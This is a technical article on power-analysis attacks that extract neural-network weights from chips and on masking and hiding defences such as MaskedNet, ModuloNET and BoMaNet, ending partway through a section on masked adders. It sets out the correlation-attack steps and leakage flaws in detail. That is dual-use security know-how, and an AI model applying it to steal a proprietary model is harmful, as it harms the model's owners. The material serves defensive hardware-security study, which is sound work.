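# Masking, hiding and noise countermeasures against power analysis of neural networks

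## How power consumption gives away a network's weights

Power analysis extracts secret data from an electronic device by measuring the electricity it draws. Cryptographers developed it in the 1990s and used it to read keys out of smart cards, even where the cipher had no known weakness. It also works on a chip that runs a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and it takes money, data and skill. Companies that build networks into cameras, cars or medical equipment therefore tend to keep the weights secret. They can block the ordinary ways of reading a chip's memory, but anyone who holds the device can still measure its power consumption.

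Engineers took most countermeasures against power analysis from cryptography and had to rework them because a neural network computes differently from a cipher. They have tested them almost entirely on small networks running on microcontrollers, FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can configure) and a few test chips, so the results may not hold for data-centre processors.

### What a neuron computes, and why that draws power

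A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by its weights $w_i$, adds up the products, adds one more stored number called the bias $b$, and passes the total through an activation function $\sigma$:

$$y = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

The most common activation function, ReLU, sets negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output $y$ then becomes an input to the next layer.

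A simple processor computes the sum one term at a time, first $w_0x_0$, then $w_0x_0 + w_1x_1$, and so on. Each step, called a multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), leaves a new running sum in a register. An attacker targets these running sums because they combine secret weights with known inputs.

Chips hold bits as voltages and use a large part of their power to switch transistors, so their power consumption depends slightly on the data. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) attacked microcontrollers that reset the wires of their data bus to 0 before every instruction. Loading a value then switches one wire for every 1 in it, so the power follows the value's Hamming weight, the number of 1 bits. Where a register overwrites one running sum with the next, the Hamming distance (the number of bits that change) is the more natural predictor of power.

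Both are approximations, since no chip spends exactly the same power on every bit. In *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models*, Jap, Breier and colleagues (2024) simulated chips whose bits leak unequally. An attacker who assumed that power followed the plain Hamming weight recovered 80.7% of 8-bit weights when the bits differed slightly and 33.5% when they differed greatly. A copy of GoogleNet, an image classifier, was useless when rebuilt from the weights recovered in the second case.

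### Correlation power analysis on one weight

The data-dependent part of the signal is tiny, and the rest of the chip's activity buries it. One power trace, a recording of the consumption over time during one inference, usually shows nothing about a particular weight. Correlation power analysis (CPA) extracts the signal from many traces:

1. Feed the device many different known inputs and record a trace for each.
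2. List every candidate for the weight. An 8-bit weight has 256 of them, from −128 to 127.
3. For each candidate and each input, work out the product that the device would have computed, and count its 1 bits.
4. At each moment of the trace, correlate the predicted counts with the measured power.
5. Keep the candidate whose correlation is furthest from zero.

If the input is 3 and the candidate weights are 5 and 6, the products are 15 and 18, or 1111 and 10010 in binary, with Hamming weights of 4 and 2. The device should therefore draw more power if the weight is 5 than if it is 6. The attacker can't tell which is correct from one reading because the baseline power is unknown, but readings for two more inputs help.

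| Input | Product if the weight is 5 | Hamming weight | Product if the weight is 6 | Hamming weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 = 101 | 2 | 6 = 110 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 = 1111 | 4 | 18 = 10010 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 = 11001 | 3 | 30 = 11110 | 4 |

Suppose that the true weight is 5 and that there is no noise. The three readings then rise and fall as 2, 4, 3. Candidate 5 has a correlation of exactly 1 with them. Candidate 6 predicts 2, 2, 4, and its correlation works out at exactly 0. The quantity is Pearson's coefficient. For candidate $i$, with predicted Hamming weights $h_{ij}$ and measured power $l_j$ over the inputs $j$,

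$$r_i = \frac{\sum_j (h_{ij}-\bar h_i)(l_j-\bar l)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (h_{ij}-\bar h_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (l_j-\bar l)^2}}$$

Adding a constant to every reading, or multiplying every reading by a positive constant, does not change $r_i$, so the attacker does not need to know how much current one bit draws.

In this example, the attacker also cannot distinguish a weight of 5 from a weight of 10 this way, however many traces they collect. A weight of 10 gives the products 10, 30 and 50, which are the products of 5 shifted one binary place to the left, so they have the same number of 1s. The ambiguity disappears once the attacker looks at a sum of two products, because the sums for 5 and 10 are no longer shifted copies of each other. *Kraken* (2026), a paper on electromagnetic attacks, likewise recommends recovering the first two weights of a group together because the correlation for the first can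 be unreliable.

The attacker uses the sum already known to find the next weight. If $w_0 = 5$ and the inputs are $x_0 = 3$ and $x_1 = 2$, the running sum is $15 + 2w_1$. A candidate of 1 gives 17 (10001 in binary, two 1s) and a candidate of 4 gives 23 (10111, four 1s). The attacker repeats the same five steps to find $w_1$, then each remaining weight of the neuron. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues did this on a Cortex-M7, a fast microcontroller, and recovered the four weights of one neuron with errors below one millionth (*A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*, 2022).

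The attack had trouble recovering signs and biases. Inputs that have passed through ReLU are never negative, so the sign bit of each product is the same in every trace and adds nothing to the correlation. The attackers had to infer signs from whether the running sum grew or shrank. Biases were even harder to recover. In simulation, the estimates came within 0.001 of the true value for 96.8% of the weights but only 35.8% of the biases, probably because rounding removes a small bias when the chip adds it to a large sum.

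Once the attacker has recovered a whole layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the known inputs for the next layer. Batina and colleagues were the first to extract complete networks this way, all of them unprotected. They held an electromagnetic probe over an opened chip, first an 8-bit microcontroller and later a 32-bit Cortex-M3, and worked out the structure as well as the weights. They identified the activation function by its running time. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds and softmax, a function common in output layers, about 800. To decide whether a neuron belonged to the current layer or the next, they ran the weight attack under both assumptions and kept the one that correlated better. Their copy of a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 200 neurons reached 98.15% accuracy, against 98.16% for the original. Their copy of a small convolutional network,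 which slides the same weights across an image, reached 78.11%, against 78.47%.

### How many traces an attack needs

A correlation that someone computes from $N$ traces of pure noise does not come out at zero. It scatters around zero with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the correct candidate has a true correlation of $\rho$, it stands out only when $\rho$ is several times larger than this scatter, say $c$ times, where $c$ depends on how many candidates compete and how sure the attacker wants to be. Solving $\rho > c/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ gives

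$$N \approx \frac{c^2}{\rho^2}$$

Halving the correlation therefore quadruples the number of traces. An attack that needs 10,000 traces at a correlation of 0.1 needs 40,000 at 0.05 and a million at 0.01. Several of the countermeasures in later sections lower $\rho$, and this rule gives the number of extra traces the attacker then needs.

The number of traces an attack needs is roughly proportional to $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and measured power, but measured attacks follow this rule only loosely. When Batina and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, they needed 10,000 traces to separate the right weight at a correlation of about 0.34, and around 50,000 at about 0.1. The rule predicts a factor of nearly twelve between the two, and they saw five. Their counts are round numbers, and wrong candidates close to the true weight also correlate with the power,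 so the gap to the nearest rival matters as much as the height of the peak. Hardware that performs many multiplications at once has a lower $\rho$, since each multiplication adds noise to an attack on the others.

### The usual attacker

Most papers assume roughly the same attacker. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) describes one who knows the network's architecture and the code that runs it, can feed the device any input, and can measure its power consumption or electromagnetic emission. Only the weights, biases and training data are secret. Assuming that the attacker knows the architecture is generous but plausible, because many products build on published designs, and the timing and shape of the traces reveal much of what isn't public.

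An attacker normally needs physical possession of a device to measure its power consumption. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) also includes remote attacks, in which software reads the sensors a device uses to manage its own power. These readings are coarser than direct measurements. They have been enough to identify network architectures but may not be enough to recover individual weights.

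A stronger attacker also owns a second device of the same type and can load it with weights of their choice. They can learn beforehand how this type of chip leaks, which is called profiling, and no longer need to assume that every bit draws the same power.

### Why a weight is not a key

The attack came from cryptography almost unchanged, but the secret is of a different kind, and this affects both sides.

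A system can replace a cryptographic key after a fixed number of uses, which caps the number of traces that anyone can collect under it. A network's weights have no such cap, because they are the product itself and stay the same for as long as the device is in service. A convolutional network also uses the same weight at many positions of one picture, so a single trace contains that weight's leakage many times over, which *Kraken* exploits. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports that the BarraCUDA attack recorded about 15 million traces in 10 days from the graphics processor of an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. At that rate, a defence that raises the number of traces needed from 10,000 to a million lengthens the recording from about ten minutes to sixteen hours.

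A network also has far more weights than a cipher key has bytes. AES-128, a common cipher, has a 16-byte key, and an attacker can attack each byte separately. ResNet-18, a modest image classifier, has about 11 million weights, and the attacker has to recover them in order because of the running sum. Joud and colleagues warned of a snowball effect, in which one badly wrong weight spoils every later estimate.

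An attacker seldom needs a network's exact weights, because a network with slightly wrong weights usually gives the same answers, whereas one wrong key bit makes a cipher's output garbage. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an ideal attacker who sees the Hamming weight or distance without noise. This attacker needed fewer than ten traces to break AES. For a trained eight-layer image network, 150,000 traces still did not yield every weight exactly, but 5,000 were enough for a copy that matched its accuracy of 84.45%.

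Rounding explains much of this. The network computed in 16-bit floating point, where the representable numbers between 8 and 16 lie about 0.008 apart. Adding either 0.001 or 0.002 to a running sum of 8 gives 8, so two neighbouring candidate weights leave identical traces. Rounding also limits how errors build up. After one weight was shifted by the smallest possible step, more than 80% of the running sums were identical again within a few additions. The warning about error propagation therefore applies to large errors, but much less to small ones.

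### Where attacks stand

An attacker who has profiled a microcontroller can recover a single weight from few power traces. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, profiled a Cortex-M4 with 50,000 traces under 500 random sets of weights. They then recovered all 32 bits of an unknown weight with 99% success from 171 traces, which take minutes at most to capture. The set-up favoured them because they targeted the first weight of the first layer, chose the input, and profiled and attacked the same physical board.

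Batina and colleagues argued that the effort of extracting a whole network grows only linearly with its size. This is true of the number of correlation attacks, but in noise-free simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, the number of traces needed grew exponentially with depth. An eight-layer network needed 5,000 traces and an eleven-layer one 20,000, while 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers. Deeper layers receive less varied inputs, many of them zero after ReLU, and a weight whose input is always zero leaks no information. With noise matched to the BarraCUDA measurements, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. Qaiss and colleagues know of no physical attack that has extracted every layer of a trained network of realistic depth and complexity from an edge device.

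Depth alone does not protect a network. The same simulations showed that an attacker who recovers only the early layers can keep them and retrain the others with much less data than training from scratch would need. The first layer is the easiest to attack, and most tests of countermeasures focus on it.

### Masking, hiding and two yardsticks

Masking, one of two families of defences, splits each sensitive value into random shares and processes them separately. Arithmetic shares add up to the value. A device that works modulo 256 can hold 15 as 200 and 71, because 200 + 71 = 271 = 256 + 15. Boolean shares combine by XOR (a bitwise operation that gives 1 where two bits differ), so the device can hold 15 as 9 and 6. The device draws new random numbers for each inference, so any single share is a random number independent of the secret.

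A first-order attack, which examines one intermediate value at a time as in the five steps above, then finds no correlation to exploit. A second-order attack can succeed against two-share masking by combining the leakage of two values, for example by multiplying the power measured at the two moments when the chip handles the shares. Using more shares forces the attacker to use a higher-order attack, but each added share requires more computation and random bits. Hardware designers build masked networks from gadgets, which are small masked circuits that each perform one operation, such as an addition or a comparison.

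Hiding makes the power signal less informative without changing the values being processed. The designer can use balanced circuits to keep power consumption constant, add noise, or misalign the signal in time by adding delays or changing the order of operations. These methods reduce the correlation but seldom bring it to zero, so an attacker can usually still succeed with more traces. The number needed grows as one over the square of the correlation. Batina and colleagues proposed both hiding, by randomising the order of multiplications within a layer, and masking, by using random masks for every neuron. They expected these defences to slow computation and increase circuit area considerably.

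To find out whether such a defence works, engineers most often run a leakage test, known as TVLA (test vector leakage assessment). They record one group of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, and at every moment of the trace compare the two average power levels:

$$t = \frac{\bar l_{\text{fixed}} - \bar l_{\text{random}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{fixed}}/n_{\text{fixed}} + s^2_{\text{random}}/n_{\text{random}}}}$$

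Here $s^2$ is the variance within a group and $n$ is the number of traces in it. A value beyond 4.5 in either direction counts as leakage. At a single moment, chance alone would produce such a value less than once in 100,000 tries. The test is quick because it requires no guess at any weight, and BarraCUDA used it to find where in the trace the weights leaked. A positive result shows that the power depends on the data, but not that someone can recover a weight. The test can also miss leakage that a more sophisticated attack would use.

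Guessing entropy measures the average effort, in bits, that an attacker still needs to find the true value after CPA has ranked all the candidates. It is 0 bits when the true weight ranks first every time, and it stays near 7 bits when the attack has learned nothing about an 8-bit weight. Casalino and colleagues used it to set a baseline on an unprotected Cortex-M4. They attacked seven weights in each of five neurons with 50,000 traces, repeated the attack with five sets of inputs, and assumed each time that the earlier weights were already known. Guessing entropy fell to 0 bits for 34 of the 35 weights and to 0.2 bits for the other.

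## Arithmetic masking of the weighted sum and the sign-bit leak

Arithmetic masking removes the known inputs that correlation power analysis depends on. Before multiplying, the device draws a random number $r$ and splits the input $a$ into two shares, $r$ and $a-r$, so the multiplier never receives $a$ itself.

### Two sums instead of one

A weighted sum is easy to compute on shares because multiplication distributes over addition:

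$$\sum_i w_i a_i + b \;=\; \sum_i w_i r_i \;+\; \Big(\sum_i w_i (a_i - r_i) + b\Big)$$

The device computes the two sums on the right separately and adds the bias to only one of them. Suppose a neuron has three inputs, weights of +1, −1 and +1, and no bias:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +1 | −1 | +1 | |
| Input $a$ | 200 | 50 | 120 | 270 |
| Share $r$ | 90 | 210 | 33 | −87 |
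| Share $a-r$ | 110 | −160 | 87 | 357 |

The partial sums −87 and 357 add up to 270. Fresh random numbers at the next inference change both partial sums but not their total.

This only works for linear operations. Applying ReLU to each partial sum would give 0 and 357, which add up to 357 rather than 270. Adding the partial sums first would put the secret-dependent total back into a register. The activation function therefore needs its own masked circuit, which a later section describes.

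The example uses weights of +1 and −1 because the designs in this section protect binarized neural networks (BNNs), whose weights and activations take only those two values. Small devices use BNNs because each weight fits in one bit and the hardware only has to copy or negate each input.

Each weight multiplies both shares of the input, so the circuit reads the weight from memory unmasked. A CPA attacker gains nothing from that read, because the weight is the same in every trace and a correlation needs something that varies. But reading a 1 may take slightly more power than reading a 0, and the masking does not hide this difference. An attacker who has profiled a second device could compare the power at that moment with levels recorded for known weights, and could average over many traces because the weight never changes. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges this gap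 and excludes profiled attacks from its threat model. It masks the inputs because single-bit weights would need Boolean shares, which make additions take more computation.

### Why the sign of the share depends on the input

Arithmetic masking is safe in cryptography because most ciphers use modular arithmetic, so results that fall outside the range wrap around. Neural networks use ordinary subtraction, which can give a negative result. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) found that the sign leaks the input. Their *MaskedNet* was the first countermeasure against power analysis built into neural-network hardware.

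Let $a$ be an 8-bit pixel between 0 and 255, and let $r$ be uniformly random over the same range. The difference $a-r$ lies between −255 and 255, so it needs nine bits, and the top bit holds the sign. The difference is not negative exactly when $r \le a$, which is true for $a+1$ of the 256 possible values of $r$:

$$P(a-r \ge 0) = \frac{a+1}{256}$$

The probability is 201/256 (79%) for $a=200$ and 51/256 (20%) for $a=50$. It averages about 75% over the brighter half of pixel values and about 25% over the darker half, which are the figures Dubey and colleagues report. The correlation between the sign bit and the top bit of the pixel is therefore about 0.5, whereas perfect masking would make it 0.

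An attacker can recover a weight from the sign-bit leak without knowing $r$. If the weight is +1, the register holds $a-r$, which is usually positive for a bright pixel. If the weight is −1, it holds $r-a$, which for $a=200$ is negative for 200 of the 256 values of $r$. The attacker sorts the traces into bright-pixel and dark-pixel groups and compares their average power. The direction of the difference gives the weight. This is a first-order attack, the kind that two-share masking is meant to stop.

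Small changes to the scheme don't remove the leak. Using $a+r$ in place of $a-r$ gives a similar one. Choosing the range of $r$ for each pixel so that $a-r$ is always uniform between −128 and 127 moves the leak to the share $r$, which would run from 73 to 328 for a pixel of 200 and from −77 to 178 for a pixel of 50. Drawing $r$ from a much wider range reduces the leak but doesn't remove it, and requires wider adders. With a 16-bit $r$, the probabilities that $a-r$ is negative still differ by 150/65,536 between pixels of 200 and 50.

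Subtraction modulo 256 removes the leak completely. As $r$ runs through its 256 values, $(a-r) \bmod 256$ also takes each value from 0 to 255 exactly once, whatever $a$ is. There is no sign any more, and the top bit is 1 for exactly half of the random numbers:

| Pixel | $a-r$ is not negative | $(a-r) \bmod 256$ has a top bit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 201 of 256 values of $r$ | 128 of 256 |
| 50 | 51 of 256 | 128 of 256 |

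The same argument holds for every other bit, so the whole share is independent of the pixel. But a neuron adds up hundreds of pixels, and if the total wraps around, its sign may no longer match that of the true sum.

### MaskedNet's masked adder tree

MaskedNet kept ordinary integers. It classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images, with a BNN that has three fully connected hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs. The circuit runs on a Kintex-7 FPGA at 24 MHz. It adds each neuron's products in an adder tree with ten rows of adders. The first row sums the products in pairs, and each later row sums the previous row's results in pairs. Registers between the rows let the tree start a new neuron every clock cycle.

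On the unprotected version, the researchers attacked the registers after the second row. Each register holds a sum of four pixels with unknown signs, so they tested 16 candidates for four weights at a time. They predicted the power from the Hamming distance between successive register values. The correct candidate's correlation crossed the 99.99% confidence threshold after 40,000 to 45,000 traces. The candidate with all four signs reversed also showed a correlation, as expected.

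The protected version sends each image through the tree twice, first as the 784 random numbers $r_i$ and then as the 784 differences $a_i - r_i$. It stores the first pass's sums until the second pass's sums are ready. A masked sign function then produces each activation as two Boolean shares, and lookup tables convert these back into arithmetic shares for the next layer, using fresh random numbers each time.

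The sign problem also occurs in the hidden layers, where the values are smaller. The tables add the products in pairs, so the true value is −2, 0 or 2, and then subtract a random number between −2 and 1. The resulting share is nonnegative with probability 1/4, 3/4 or 1, respectively, and a share of 4 can only come from a true value of 2. To reduce this leak, Dubey and colleagues computed the sign bit in all layers with balanced logic, which draws nearly the same power for a 0 as for a 1. They could still tell the two apart after about 40,000 traces, and they call the sign bit the only unmasked part of the circuit.

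With the random number generator switched off, the circuit is equivalent to an unmasked one, and attacks on the adder tree, an activation result and the output layer all produced clear correlation peaks. The paper reports that 200 traces were needed for success. With the generator on, the same first-order attacks failed with 100,000 traces, but a second-order attack on the activation function succeeded with far fewer.

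The gap between 200 and 100,000 traces overstates the evidence that the adder tree is protected. The separate attack on the tree's weights needed at least 40,000 traces on the unprotected circuit, so the figure of 200 probably belongs to an easier target, such as the activation. For the weights, 100,000 traces is only about two and a half times the 40,000. The board also had low noise, which favours the attacker.

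The costs below count LUTs, the small lookup tables that serve as an FPGA's basic logic cells, and flip-flops, its one-bit storage cells:

| | Unmasked | Masked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles per image | 3,192 | 7,248 | 2.3 |
| LUTs | 20,296 | 55,508 | 2.7 |
| Flip-flops | 18,733 | 33,290 | 1.8 |
| Memory blocks | 81 | 111 | 1.4 |

The paper's abstract instead gives 2.8 times for latency and 2.3 times for area. The two appear to be swapped, since the measured latency ratio is 2.3 and the LUT ratio is close to 2.8. The table's figures also fit the design better. The adder tree processes the two shares in turn, and these two passes account for 6,384 cycles. The other masked steps plausibly add the remaining 864. Most of the extra LUTs go into the activation function and the conversion between types of shares.

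### Changing the network to suit the mask

*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) called MaskedNet only partially masked and replaced its arithmetic shares with Boolean ones. Masking every addition bit by bit in this way closes the sign-bit leak but needs a much larger circuit. ModuloNET went back to arithmetic shares and changed the network instead. This is possible because a neural network, unlike a standard cipher, doesn't have to compute one exact function, and a slightly different network that classifies equally well is just as useful.

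In ModuloNET every addition is modulo a number $K$, a power of two. The sign can be recovered as long as the true total stays between $-K/2$ and $K/2$. Nonnegative totals keep their value, and negative totals wrap around into the upper half of the range. With $K = 32{,}768$, a total of 270 stays 270 and a total of −270 becomes 32,498. The activation function therefore outputs +1 if the total is below $K/2$, which means its top bit is 0, and −1 if the top bit is 1. The top bit of the total still reveals the secret sign, but the masked circuit holds the total only as two shares, and the top bit of either share alone is random.

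If $K$ is too small, large totals wrap too far and end up with the wrong sign. Dubey and colleagues measured the error rate on MNIST for different values:

| Modulus $K$ | Largest total that keeps its sign | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{13}$ | about 4,096 | 35.86% |
| $2^{14}$ | about 8,192 | 1.5% |
| $2^{15}$ | about 16,384 | 1.23% |
| $2^{17}$ | about 65,536 | 1.24% |

The design uses $K = 2^{15}$, so every sum takes 15 bits. The first layer needs this many because it adds up pixels, which the network shifts to the range from −128 to 127, whereas later layers add up values of +1 and −1. In principle 784 such pixels could add up to about 100,000, six times the limit for a signed 15-bit number. The scheme relies on real images producing much smaller sums. The paper says the choice of $K$ depends on new inputs resembling the training data, so an unusual image could flip the output of some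 neurons.

Training also had to change, because of batch normalization, a step that shifts and rescales each neuron's total $y$ to $\psi y + \varphi$ so that a deep network trains reliably. The constants $\psi$ and $\varphi$ are fractions, and multiplying by them in the circuit would spoil the simple arithmetic. But the activation only needs the sign, and if $\psi$ is positive,

$$\psi y + \varphi \ge 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad y + \frac{\varphi}{\psi} \ge 0$$

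The researchers therefore restricted the scale to positive values during training. Afterwards they added $\varphi/\psi$ to the bias and rounded the result to an integer. The finished network has no separate normalization step, and its weights are still +1 and −1.

The output layer also needed a new rule. A BNN normally picks the class with the highest score, but a score of −5 wraps to 32,763 and would beat a score of 40. ModuloNET instead picks the highest score below $K/2$, which is the highest non-negative score. If there is none, it picks the highest score overall, because the least negative score wraps to the largest number.

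Dubey and colleagues believed they were the first to use modular arithmetic directly in inference. *WrapNet* (2021) uses a related idea for a different purpose. It lets sums overflow in very low-precision integers, then applies a periodic activation function that gives the same result with or without the overflow.

The modular BNN was slightly less accurate than an ordinary BNN, reaching 98.77% against 99.04% on MNIST. A convolutional version reached 87.83% on CIFAR-10, against 88.60% for its ordinary counterpart. These figures come from software, and the MNIST network, with four layers of 4,096 neurons, was larger than the one the researchers then built in hardware.

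### ModuloNET's masked circuit

The hardware version has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and adds one product per clock cycle. Its masked form has two parallel accumulators, one for each share. For each pixel $p$, the circuit draws a fresh 15-bit random number $r$, then adds $p-r$ to one accumulator and $r$ to the other, negating both or neither depending on the weight. Modulo $K$, the negative of a uniformly random number is also uniformly random, so each accumulator's contents are statistically independent of the weight.

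The activation function must compute the top bit of the sum of two shares without forming that sum. This bit depends on the top bits of the shares and on the carry from the lower bits. ModuloNET computes only the carry, in a tree whose depth grows logarithmically with the number of bits, whereas MaskedNet passes it through a chain of 19 steps.

Computing a carry requires AND operations, and these are harder to mask than additions. Let the bits $x$ and $y$ be split into Boolean shares, so that $x = x_0 \oplus x_1$ and $y = y_0 \oplus y_1$, where $\oplus$ is XOR. The product $xy$ then consists of four partial products. ModuloNET combines them by a method known as domain-oriented masking, with a fresh random bit $z$:

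$$c_0 = x_0y_0 \oplus (x_0y_1 \oplus z), \qquad c_1 = x_1y_1 \oplus (x_1y_0 \oplus z)$$

The two outputs XOR to $xy$ because $z$ cancels. Without $z$, the first output would be $x_0y$, which is always 0 when $y$ is 0 and so would leak information about $y$. If $z$ arrives late, the circuit can still produce the unprotected value for a moment, which is called a glitch. A register after the brackets holds the values back until $z$ has taken effect.

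The activation is split into two one-bit Boolean shares, but the next layer uses 15-bit arithmetic shares. A conversion circuit pads both Boolean shares with the same 14 random bits, which cancel under XOR, and then converts the padded shares into arithmetic shares one bit at a time. Before the output layer, another circuit converts arithmetic shares back to Boolean ones, and masked comparators and selectors then find the winning class in a two-stage search.

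The paper also includes proofs that assume an attacker who can observe one wire and every signal that feeds it since the last register. Dubey and colleagues show that nothing this attacker sees depends on the secret in the weighted sum, the activation function and the parts of the output layer that compare and select. For the two conversion circuits, they prove only a weaker property that ignores glitches. The proof for the weighted sum also assumes that the attacker cannot observe the circuit that first combines the pixel, the random number and the weight.

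### What ModuloNET costs and how it fared

Compared with BoMaNet, the earlier fully masked design, ModuloNET needs 34.2% fewer flip-flops and 42.6% fewer LUTs. (One list in the paper has the two percentages the wrong way round.) Both designs process one addition per cycle and have nearly the same network:

| | Unmasked | BoMaNet | ModuloNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUTs | 1,833 | 9,833 | 5,635 |
| Flip-flops | 1,125 | 7,624 | 5,009 |
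| Clock cycles per image | 2,913,294 | 2,938,286 | 2,914,134 |
| Random bits per cycle | 0 | 73 | 96 |

Masking with modular shares takes only 840 extra cycles out of 2.9 million, because the second accumulator works in parallel with the first. A 15-bit adder with Boolean shares takes about 716 LUTs, 788 flip-flops and 45 random bits per cycle. Modular shares need only an extra ordinary adder for the second share, which takes 5 to 10 LUTs, and 15 random bits. But the activation function, the conversions and the output layer offset most of this saving, so ModuloNET still needs about three times the LUTs of its unmasked version, slightly more than MaskedNet's 2.7 times. It also uses more random bits per cycle than BoMaNet.

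The researchers also masked a small convolutional network, where the number of LUTs grew by a factor of only 1.9, from 3,517 to 6,583. The unmasked version already contains a lot of control logic for selecting parts of the image, and this logic needs no mask because it does not depend on the weights. More layers would barely enlarge either circuit, since every layer reuses the same masked parts, but each additional layer takes time. All these circuits are specific to BNNs. The later *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2023) looked for a middle way between pure hardware and pure software protection, since each limits either speed or flexibility.

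The leakage test ran on a Spartan-6 FPGA at 1.5 MHz, slow enough to keep the signals of neighbouring clock cycles apart. The full network would take 1.9 seconds per image at that speed, or about six weeks for two million traces. The researchers therefore cut the hidden layers to 64 neurons, which by their formula shortens an inference to about 0.04 seconds. They argue that the result carries over to the full network because the circuit repeats the same steps for every neuron. They recorded one million traces with a fixed input and one million with random inputs. The t-scores exceeded the limit of 4.5 with the random number generator off, but stayed within it with the generator on, both for the complete design and for each masked part on its own. The researchers also tested one short, randomly chosen stretch of the inference with up to ten million traces and found no leakage.

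Testing the first layer required a special version of the circuit that splits all the pixels into shares beforehand and stores them. The normal hardware loads raw pixels throughout that layer, which consumes different amounts of power for a fixed image than for random ones, so the test would have reported a leak unrelated to the weights.

Dubey and colleagues say that their design makes stealing the network as hard as a purely mathematical attack, which reconstructs the weights from the network's answers and needs at least $2^{21.5}$ queries, or about three million, for a much smaller network. This comparison favours the defence, because the threat model excludes profiled attacks and the paper treats attacks that combine several values as out of scope. The million traces without detectable leakage are a lower limit on what a first-order attacker without profiling needs.

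The test also could not have detected a leak from reading the unmasked weights. The device read the same weights in both groups of traces, so any power consumption that depends only on the weights cancels when the test subtracts one group's average from the other's. Detecting this leak would require comparing traces recorded with different weights.

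## Boolean masking of a whole network with masked adders

BoMaNet (2020) avoids the sign-bit leak by using Boolean shares instead of arithmetic ones. Every bit of either share, including the sign bit, is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the number is.

Ordinary adders don't work on Boolean shares. Suppose the device holds 15 as the shares 9 and 6, and 3 as the shares 1 and 2. Adding share by share gives 10 and 8, which recombine to 10 ⊕ 8 = 2 instead of the correct sum, 18. Dubey and colleagues therefore rewrote each addition as a series of XOR and AND operations on single bits, and masked those operations.

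BoMaNet runs a BNN with three hidden layers of 1,010 neurons on a Spartan-6 FPGA to classify MNIST digits. It has one adder, which handles one product per clock cycle, whereas MaskedNet has a tree of adders. Its sums are 20 bits wide, which is enough for any image, since 784 pixels of at most 255 sum to at most 199,920 and a signed 20-bit number goes up to 524,287. Unlike ModuloNET, the design therefore needs no change to the network and loses no accuracy. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) later gave the circuit a faster adder and tested an AND gate that uses fewer resources.

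### Why XOR is easy and AND is not

Let the bits $a$ and $b$ have the shares $a_0, a_1$ and $b_0, b_1$. XOR works share by share because the order of the terms doesn't matter:

$$a \oplus b = (a_0 \oplus b_0) \oplus (a_1 \oplus b_1)$$

One part of the circuit handles the shares numbered 0 and another part those numbered 1, so neither ever holds both shares of anything. AND produces four products:

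$$ab = (a_0 \oplus a_1)(b_0 \oplus b_1) = a_0b_0 \oplus a_0b_1 \oplus a_1b_0 \oplus a_1b_1$$

Computing the AND of $a$ and $b$ share by share would give only $a_0b_0$ and $a_1b_1$. If $a = 1$ is held as (0, 1) and $b = 1$ as (1, 0), both products are 0, so the result would be 0 instead of 1. The circuit also needs the cross products $a_0b_1$ and $a_1b_0$.

As in ModuloNET's masked AND gate, the danger comes from adding the products. The first two add to $a_0b_0 \oplus a_0b_1 = a_0b$, which leaks $b$.

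### Trichina's gate and the glitch

BoMaNet uses an AND gate named after the cryptographer Elena Trichina. It starts from a fresh random bit $r$ and XORs the products into it one at a time:

$$c_0 = r, \qquad c_1 = \big((r \oplus a_0b_0) \oplus a_0b_1\big) \oplus a_1b_0 \oplus a_1b_1$$

The two outputs XOR to $ab$. On paper, every intermediate value contains $r$ and is therefore random:

| Products added so far | Value on the wire | Value if $r$ has not arrived |
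|---|---|---|
| $a_0b_0$ | $r \oplus a_0b_0$ | $a_0b_0$ |
| $a_0b_0,\ a_0b_1$ | $r \oplus a_0b$ | $a_0b$ |
| all four | $r \oplus ab$ | $ab$ |

The last column matters because signals in a real circuit take different amounts of time to travel. If all wires start at 0 and $r$ arrives last, the XOR gate that adds $a_0b_1$ briefly outputs $a_0b$ before it settles on the right value. This glitch lasts for a fraction of a clock cycle, but switching the wire up and down uses power. The glitch happens in half of the inferences when $b$ is 1 and in none when $b$ is 0. In the adder, $b$ can be a bit of the running sum, which an attacker can predict for each guess at the weights. A first-order attack would therefore work again, even though the algebra of the gate is correct.

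Dubey and colleagues prevented this by putting flip-flops in front of the XOR gates. A flip-flop passes on its value only when the clock ticks, so $r \oplus a_0b_0$ has a full cycle to settle before it is XORed with $a_0b_1$. Only the XOR gate that combines $r$ with $a_0b_0$ has no flip-flop before it. A glitch there is harmless because it involves only one share of $a$ and one share of $b$.

The protected gate takes four clock cycles, while an ordinary AND gate needs only part of one. Dubey and colleagues chose it because it is simple. Other masked gates offer stronger guarantees but need more area, time and random bits.

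The design software can also undo this protection. It normally merges logic and moves flip-flops to make a circuit smaller, without keeping the shares apart. The researchers had to switch off these optimizations for the masked parts.

### A masked adder from three gates

A full adder takes one bit from each of two numbers and a carry from the position below, and produces a sum bit $S$ and a new carry $C$:

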